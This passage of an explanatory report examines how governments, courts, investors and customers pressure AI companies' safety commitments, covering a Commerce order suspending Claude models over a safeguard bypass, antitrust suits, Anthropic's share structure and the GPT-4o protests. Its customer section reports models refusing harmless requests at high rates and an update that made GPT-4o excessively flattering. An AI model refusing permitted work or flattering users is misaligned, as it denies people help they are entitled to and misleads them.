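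State officials have also taken action. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law the day before the FTC's subpoenas. On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws.

### The order that shut down Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying (Anthropic,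 2026).

Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards limit its use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified Amazon as the company that had found the bypass. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details.

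The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, after about 18 days. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer or the government became less worried.

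Commerce got new promises from Anthropic in under three weeks, whereas the Pentagon got none in seven months. One likely reason is that Commerce had stopped all sales of Anthropic's most advanced models, while the Pentagon could exclude Claude only from military work. Commerce also asked for testing and cooperation on security, which Anthropic broadly favours, while the Pentagon asked it to give up limits it considered matters of principle. It was hard for the company to satisfy both demands, because the Pentagon had called Claude a risk in March partly over what it might refuse to do, and Commerce stopped the sales in June because users might get past the models' refusals.

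The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it complied with a government request to begin with a small group of trusted partners, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but objected to officials choosing his customers. His objection seems partly justified, because the Commerce Department acted without publishing a standard that a company could meet in advance, and Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which export controls were used this way. Promises made under such pressure are voluntary only in that no statute requires them.

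### Competition law

US antitrust law makes it risky for rival companies to promise restraint together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and federal officials, state attorneys general and customers can sue over them. Republican officials had already used antitrust law against climate alliances.

The first case against an AI slowdown came from customers. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four developers in the federal trial court for Northern California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Their theory, according to the Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and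 Google made illegal agreement* (2026), is that subscribers pay for a product that competition keeps improving. If rivals agree to improve it more slowly, subscribers get less for their money, much as they would if the rivals agreed to raise prices.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let rivals argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that racing is dangerous.

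The subscribers' harder task is to prove that there was an agreement. A company can publicly endorse an essay without accepting a limit on training, and courts require more than rivals saying or doing similar things. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, but US law generally protects companies that lobby together. The plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so Anthropic's delay of its own training in November would be lawful under their theory.

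The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies promise one another. Warning each other about attacks is fairly safe, and US antitrust authorities have said that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Agreeing on common safety tests is riskier, especially if the tests keep smaller rivals out. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date would be the riskiest, though it would also do the most to slow the race.

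Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out and that the exemption would then free the incumbents from competing with one another. In October the administration likewise called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

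Some critics thought the waiver unnecessary. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing doctrine already allows companies to cooperate on preventing a catastrophe. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". These objections are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow and to let smaller companies take part, but they don't help a company that wants to slow down and fears its rivals won't. Anthropic's scaling policy makes a delay depend partly on how close its competitors are, and competition law limits how far the company can settle that question with them.

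Ferguson's suspicion isn't a ruling, and a waiver from his agency might not bind a private plaintiff. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from a suit like the subscribers'. Until it does, any lawyer advising an AI company has a reason to prefer promises the company can make alone.

### How the administration answered calls for a slower pace

Officials can criticise a company's ideas without any special legal power, provided they don't coerce anyone. Trump first responded to the September appeals by calling the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He rejected calls for regulation and announced an AI task force. On 29 September he invited the heads of leading technology companies to the White House, where they signed an agreement to police themselves.

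The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent the model from hacking into systems.
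2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. All but xAI had also joined the Biden administration's pledges in 2023. The Accord goes further than those pledges by involving the board and by asking outsiders to check the controls as well as the models. But it shares their main weakness, which is that each company has wide discretion over how strictly outsiders will examine it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. Asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens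 probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The Accord also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. It therefore presses companies to tighten their internal controls, but is also an alternative to the slower pace and binding rules that Amodei had requested. Gantt's worry about promises that replace law applies more directly here than to any company's own policy, because the president offering the promise had just rejected regulation. The text does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

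The Accord may still have some legal effect, because a signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor or a board committee would risk an FTC case. The agency confirmed its investigation the day after the signing.

### Election money

Only Congress can turn the Accord into law, and AI companies and their investors spent heavily in 2026 to influence congressional elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but must act independently of the candidates they support. These committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

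Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

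Both networks fight over laws, and neither asks a company to change its own safety promises. But Leading the Future puts indirect pressure on companies that favour safety rules by trying to defeat the politicians who sponsor those rules. The clearest case was that of Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Donors to OpenAI's side paid to defeat him, while Anthropic's allies paid to elect him.

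| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, opposed him | Flint lost |
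| California, House | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez and spent $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gomez lost |
| Florida, House | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | Moskowitz won |

The figures come from Stan and from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

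The networks then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. When AI money did enter such races, the side it backed mostly lost. White (2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency committees together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and finds that they backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Public First had losses among the Republicans it backed and did better with Democrats. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned further gift of $25 million.

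These losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Many Republicans would have lost anyway, because Democrats won both houses of Congress, as El Cronista reports in *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026). The money may still have affected policy. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. If she is right, its successes would be bills that legislators never introduced, which wouldn't show up in election results.

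### Officials outside the United States

Governments elsewhere have mostly pressed companies to tighten their safety commitments. Britain and South Korea collected the Seoul pledges in 2024, and the European Union has gone further by combining a voluntary commitment with a law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Signing is optional, but signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, so the Commission can press for a commitment without threatening to punish those that decline.

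China's public response to the slowdown proposal was hostile. In his essay, Amodei had openly aimed to slow Chinese progress and widen America's lead. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*, a state newspaper, as replying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The newspaper objected to who would write the rules and who would benefit, but did not demand that any company weaken its safeguards.

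## What power do investors have over safety commitments?

Investors cannot order an AI company to keep or drop a safety commitment. They can refuse to fund it, vote, sue or sell their shares, and the effect depends on the company's finances and charter. Anthropic's charter gives outside investors very little voting power, but in November 2026 the company raised about $93.5 billion from investors who knew that seven founders could outvote them. A month earlier, the official who oversees New York City's pension funds had asked the company to wait.

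### How investors can press a company

Refusing money works best against a company that is short of it, and Anthropic wasn't. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its purchases and leases fell due within 12 months. It could have postponed its share offering without running out of cash. But its total commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion, so it may need investors again unless its revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. Investors can also keep some influence after a deal is signed by providing money in stages and withholding later payments.

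Electing directors is the strongest power shareholders have at an ordinary company, because the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. A small investor can win board seats if large investors vote with it. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board with the votes of big asset managers.

Shareholder proposals are cheaper but weaker, because a board can ignore an advisory vote, though directors who ignore a majority may lose support at the next election. Under US securities rules, an investor can put a proposal on the ballot after holding $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or a smaller stake for longer. Anyone who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering must therefore wait until at least November 2027. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator,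 said they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company may leave a proposal off its ballot, which gave companies more freedom to exclude proposals in 2026.

Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting their duties. Such suits rarely succeed, but they are expensive to defend and can reveal internal documents.

Selling is the simplest option for a small shareholder, but Anthropic's largest holders could not sell all their shares at first. The Tech Portal reports that the offering's terms stop most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% for up to 365 days. About 3.6 billion shares are exempt, including up to a tenth of what employees other than the founders hold. A fund that tracks a share index has even less choice, because it must own the companies in the index whatever its managers think of them.

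### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware law governs Anthropic and most other large American companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe it and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. If directors meet both duties, courts apply the business judgement rule and do not ask whether the decision was wise.

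The law comes closest to Friedman's view of managers in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-ads site Craigslist, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, together controlled the company. They had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, and said they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture. The court struck the defence down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt a policy whose declared aim is to avoid maximising the company's value for its shareholders.

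That ruling puts few safety commitments at risk, because directors can nearly always argue that safety protects the company's value over time. A Delaware judge was generous to such arguments in a more recent case, *Simeone v. Walt Disney* (2023). Disney had criticised a Florida law on classroom teaching about sexual orientation, and the state then took away the company's control of the special district around its theme park. A shareholder demanded internal records, claiming that the directors had put their politics ahead of his investment. The judge turned him down because directors may consider employees' views and the company's reputation when deciding whether to take a public position. An ordinary company that lost a Pentagon contract over a usage restriction could defend itself in much the same way.

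Investors can also use lawsuits to press for more safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million in 2021. By analogy, an AI company's directors could be held liable if they had no way of learning about dangerous behaviour in its models, or if they ignored warnings. A frontier safety policy therefore gives directors some legal protection, provided the company follows it.

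Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest deserves. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

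That standard protects almost any reasonable choice. A board could delay a model for a year on safety grounds, or release it on schedule because a rival's would be worse, and a court would probably accept either. Public benefit status thus allows directors to put safety before profit but does not require them to. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, even if this reduced the near-term value of their shares. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to claim that a delay surprised them.

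Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Someone harmed by a model can bring an ordinary claim for damages, but the directors owe that person no duty under the public benefit statute. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, the lower threshold is $2 million, which bought about 24,100 shares at the offering price; 2% of the company would have cost roughly $22 billion. A medium-sized pension fund can therefore own enough shares to sue, and it could argue that the board gave either too little weight to safety or too much.

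### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company. A nonprofit controlled it, and the nonprofit's directors were responsible for a mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Investors owned stakes in a subsidiary that capped their profits, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

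On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The investors couldn't overturn Altman's dismissal, so they made it too difficult for the board to maintain. Venture firms lobbied for his return, and some looked into suing, though the board's duty to a charitable mission would have given it a good defence. One of the firms, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and many of the staff stood to lose a large payment.

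Microsoft had more leverage. It supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on and had the right to use its technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, and Microsoft then said that other OpenAI employees could follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman days earlier. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed.

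The staff's threat to leave was probably decisive, but Microsoft made it believable by offering them jobs. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have had to look for work separately. The directors instead faced the prospect of an empty company whose researchers were doing the same work for Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. In that case, dismissing Altman would have done nothing for safety, even if safety had been the reason for dismissing him.

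Disagreement over safety was probably not the main reason OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in calming the dispute, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. But Ilya Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, also supports this account. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

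The directors' complaint about Altman bore on safety because a board that oversees safety depends on honest reports from the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a 2024 podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so it could not tell how well they worked. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a version of GPT-4 needed a safety review. By her account, Altman told a senior executive that the legal department had said it did not, but the company's top lawyer did not recall saying so. The testimony gives much less support to the claim that the directors acted to stop Altman from building dangerous models too fast.

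In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, with Microsoft owning about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand conditions because they supervise charities. One condition, which came from these officials rather than investors, requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding matters of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance those interests against others.

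### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

Investors responded to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in different ways. 1789 Capital, a venture firm whose partners include the president's son Donald Trump Jr., withdrew from a planned investment in the company, reportedly on ideological grounds. The withdrawal had no visible effect. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation, so other investors were evidently willing to take the firm's place.

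Some existing investors reportedly urged Anthropic to calm the dispute. An order cutting the company off from every military contractor could have destroyed much of its value. But investors could want the dispute calmed without wanting the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei apologised in March for the tone of his leaked post and kept both limits. This is consistent with investors having influenced his tone but not the limits, although he may have apologised without prompting.

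In April, "values-led investors" publicly supported Anthropic by joining a court brief. This required little of them and didn't commit them to anything afterwards. It could still help the company by showing judges that the designation worried people with money at stake and that not every shareholder saw the limits as a waste.

Anthropic's biggest corporate investors had divided interests. The Tech Portal values Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each, based on the offering price. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, and both signed Pentagon agreements for their own AI on looser terms than Anthropic would accept. If CNN's report is right, Amazon also found the weakness in Fable 5 that led the Commerce Department to halt its sale. Such an investor can affect a safety commitment as a supplier, a rival or a source of information without using its rights as a shareholder.

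### Who controls Anthropic's votes

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes before its offering, then sold one of them to the public. The table is based on the company's registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other holders | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
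| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders did not previously have extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan to give them extra votes was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also names the New York Times as a model. The newspaper is a close parallel for the Trust because its controlling family elects about 70% of the board through a special class of shares.

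The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts whenever the company issues more Class A shares, so that it always comes to 50.1%. If the Class A shares have *A* votes, the founders' single share has

*F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*.

If every Class A holder opposed the founders' company, they would lose with *A* votes out of 2.004*A*, or 49.9%. Anthropic states in its filing that Class A buyers cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

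Outside investors can't reach 49.9% of the vote, because the founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has 1.6% of the total vote from those shares. Together the seven founders have 11.2%, which leaves 38.7% for everyone else. Without the Class F share, the founders would have about 22% of the vote, and a coalition of large funds could outvote them.

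The seven founders, including Dario Amodei, each have one vote inside Founder LLC on how to cast the Class F share, so any four of them can generally decide. If they fail to reach a majority, for instance because one abstains and the others tie, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Outside investors could decide the result only in that case.

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and neither the founders nor the public can outvote it on those seats. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it elects could. The board also approves changes to the scaling policy, so those directors could stop the company from weakening it.

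However, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. If he is right, the structure protects Anthropic's commitments well against outside shareholders but poorly against a change of mind inside the company. The OpenAI case suggests that staff could defeat the Trust even without a vote, if enough of them threatened to follow a dismissed chief executive elsewhere.

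The structure also leaves the founders open to financial temptation. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept a holding worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. They gain as much from a rising share price as any other investor with a stake that size. The trustees have no such interest, which is a good reason to give them the majority of the board instead of the founders.

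KSL reports further protections. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that nominates directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term.

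The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. But the board would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of those directors in any one year.

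Even the state might struggle to gain control by owning shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would give the fund about 25% of the vote, unless the law creating it also changed the company's charter.

### The letters before the offering

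Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, manages pension funds for more than 750,000 city workers and retirees. In October 2026 he wrote to Amodei and urged him to pause Anthropic's US IPO. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that he wanted the company to address concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development before it sold shares. Amodei had called for an industry slowdown, and Levine argued that a company asking for prudence about the technology should be equally prudent about "the timing of an IPO".

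The city's funds had only about $7 million of their more than $325 billion in Anthropic, through private equity holdings, which was far too little for a threat to sell to have much effect. Levine wrote anyway, arguing that he would soon have no choice about investing. The funds track the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, and once Anthropic joined it they would "automatically become long-term investors", his office told AFP in a report carried by Daily Sabah. An investor who can't refuse to buy or freely sell has to rely on persuasion, which is most likely to work before the company has the money.

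Six state officials also sent a letter about the offering. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay it over safety concerns (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). It also asked the two lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale, and on 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. An offering of this size can't easily go ahead without the banks, but they stood to share more than half a billion dollars in fees.

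These campaigns ask for both more safety and more shareholder power. Levine had already objected to founder control at SpaceX in a May letter with the heads of two other public pension funds, for New York State and California. NYC Comptroller (2026) describes SpaceX's reported governance as the most favourable to management ever brought to US public markets at that scale. SpaceX still listed its shares in June.

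The two demands can conflict. If ordinary shareholders controlled Anthropic, they could elect directors who would drop a costly limit or cancel a delay, and many of them bought the shares to make money. Levine reasonably replies that founders whom nobody can remove may also abandon their promises, leaving outside investors with no remedy. Anthropic showed that this risk is real when it replaced its original pledge to pause. The best way to reconcile the demands would be to keep the Trust's majority on the board and remove the founders' 50.1%. Shareholders could then choose three of the seven directors, who could demand information but couldn't abandon the commitments on their own.

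The letters did not delay the offering. Anthropic had contacted Levine by the day after news of his letter broke, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which relayed a post on X. The company made no public concession. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier, and trading began the next day. On 20 November the company said the banks had bought a further 147 million shares at the same price. That brought the total to about $93.5 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO bank closed position meant to stabilize stock*. Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion privately.

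Anthropic could ignore the letters because demand for its shares was so high. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that investors had ordered many times more shares than were on sale, and that Anthropic dictated terms even to its bankers. If one cautious pension fund stayed away, another buyer would take its shares. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day, but technology stocks were falling generally, so the drop is little evidence that investors objected to Anthropic's governance.

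It is harder to say whether the letters affected what Anthropic did afterwards. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Yet eleven days after the listing, the company announced its six-week training delay without waiting for rivals. Levine had asked for a move in this direction, but Amodei had argued for a slower pace since September, before Levine wrote.

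### Votes on AI at other companies

Investors in the large listed technology companies have voted on AI proposals for several years, mostly on requests for a report. Some shareholders seek tighter safeguards by asking how a company controls misinformation, obtains its training data or oversees AI risk. Others want looser safeguards and object to the existing ones, usually alleging political or religious bias.

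Three shareholder proposals to tighten AI commitments won large minorities of the vote in 2024. In February, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. In June, a similar request from the federation won about 43% at Netflix. In December, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of how the company obtained data to train AI. That request came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that often attacks corporate social policies. Some conservative investors may thus want stricter rules on AI, at least where privacy and property are at stake.

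In 2025 shareholders at Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rejected every proposal that outside investors put on the ballot, including those on AI. In February, Apple's shareholders voted down another National Legal and Policy Center request, this time about the ethics of acquiring and using data for AI. The regulator then withdrew from disputes over the ballot, which made 2026 harder for anyone filing a proposal, whether to strengthen or loosen safeguards. Proposals to loosen safeguards have weaker prospects because they resemble the anti-ESG proposals that usually win only a few per cent of the vote.

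Vote percentages for shareholder proposals are not comparable between companies, because voting rights differ. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta. A 2024 proposal on AI and misinformation won about 17% of the vote at Meta, which is more than two-fifths of the roughly 39% that Zuckerberg does not hold.

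The same calculation will apply to Anthropic's first shareholder proposals. If 37.5% of outside voters supported one, as at Apple, but the founders opposed it, official support would be about 14.5%.

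## Do customers punish AI companies for too much caution or for too little?

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders, but customers can still cancel. Customers have pressed AI companies to be both more and less cautious, sometimes over the same product. In April 2025 many ChatGPT users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). When the company removed GPT-4o altogether that August, other users organised to get it back.

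### Refusals of harmless requests

Customers' most direct reason to want weaker safeguards is that models refuse harmless requests, and how often this happens varies widely by model. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on biology questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, refused 41.7%. Judging by the totals, both models refused every question outside the harmless group, so Opus's extra refusals added no protection on this test.

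Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of all the questions, harmless or not. Switching to one of them would help a biologist avoid refusals, but it would also help someone who intends harm. The test included only 12 harmless questions, each asked five times. Wording also had a large effect, since Nova Pro refused 86.7% of the same questions under a different framing. A single refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a customer will experience.

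Refusal rates haven't moved in one direction across the industry either. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refuse a task after a prompt assigns them a persona with a particular social background. Newer versions of Meta's Llama almost stopped doing this, and Alibaba's Qwen models improved. But Google's Gemma 2 series did worse than its predecessors, and one of its mid-sized models refused 13.18% of the time on one task. Companies have released several generations of models since then.

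Angry posts are weak evidence of what customers think about safeguards, because customers get angry about other things too. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked how Reddit users reacted to new models and found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion worsened. One of the main complaints was about new weekly limits on Claude usage. Someone who only counted the negative posts could have mistaken complaints about these limits for complaints about caution.

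### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted protests and petitions, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Sam Altman brought the old model back for paying users within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said that people's work depended on it. Many users also resented having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they show why committed supporters protested but not how many customers agreed with them.

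The campaign to restore GPT-4o only partly counts as pressure to loosen a safety commitment. OpenAI had not promised to retire the model for safety reasons, but it did claim that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). A member of its technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI therefore restored a model that it considered worse for some customers.

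Users next complained about a safeguard. On 2 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Users who had just won back GPT-4o could now get a reply from another model when they wrote about something painful. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat, and he explained the practice but did not withdraw it.

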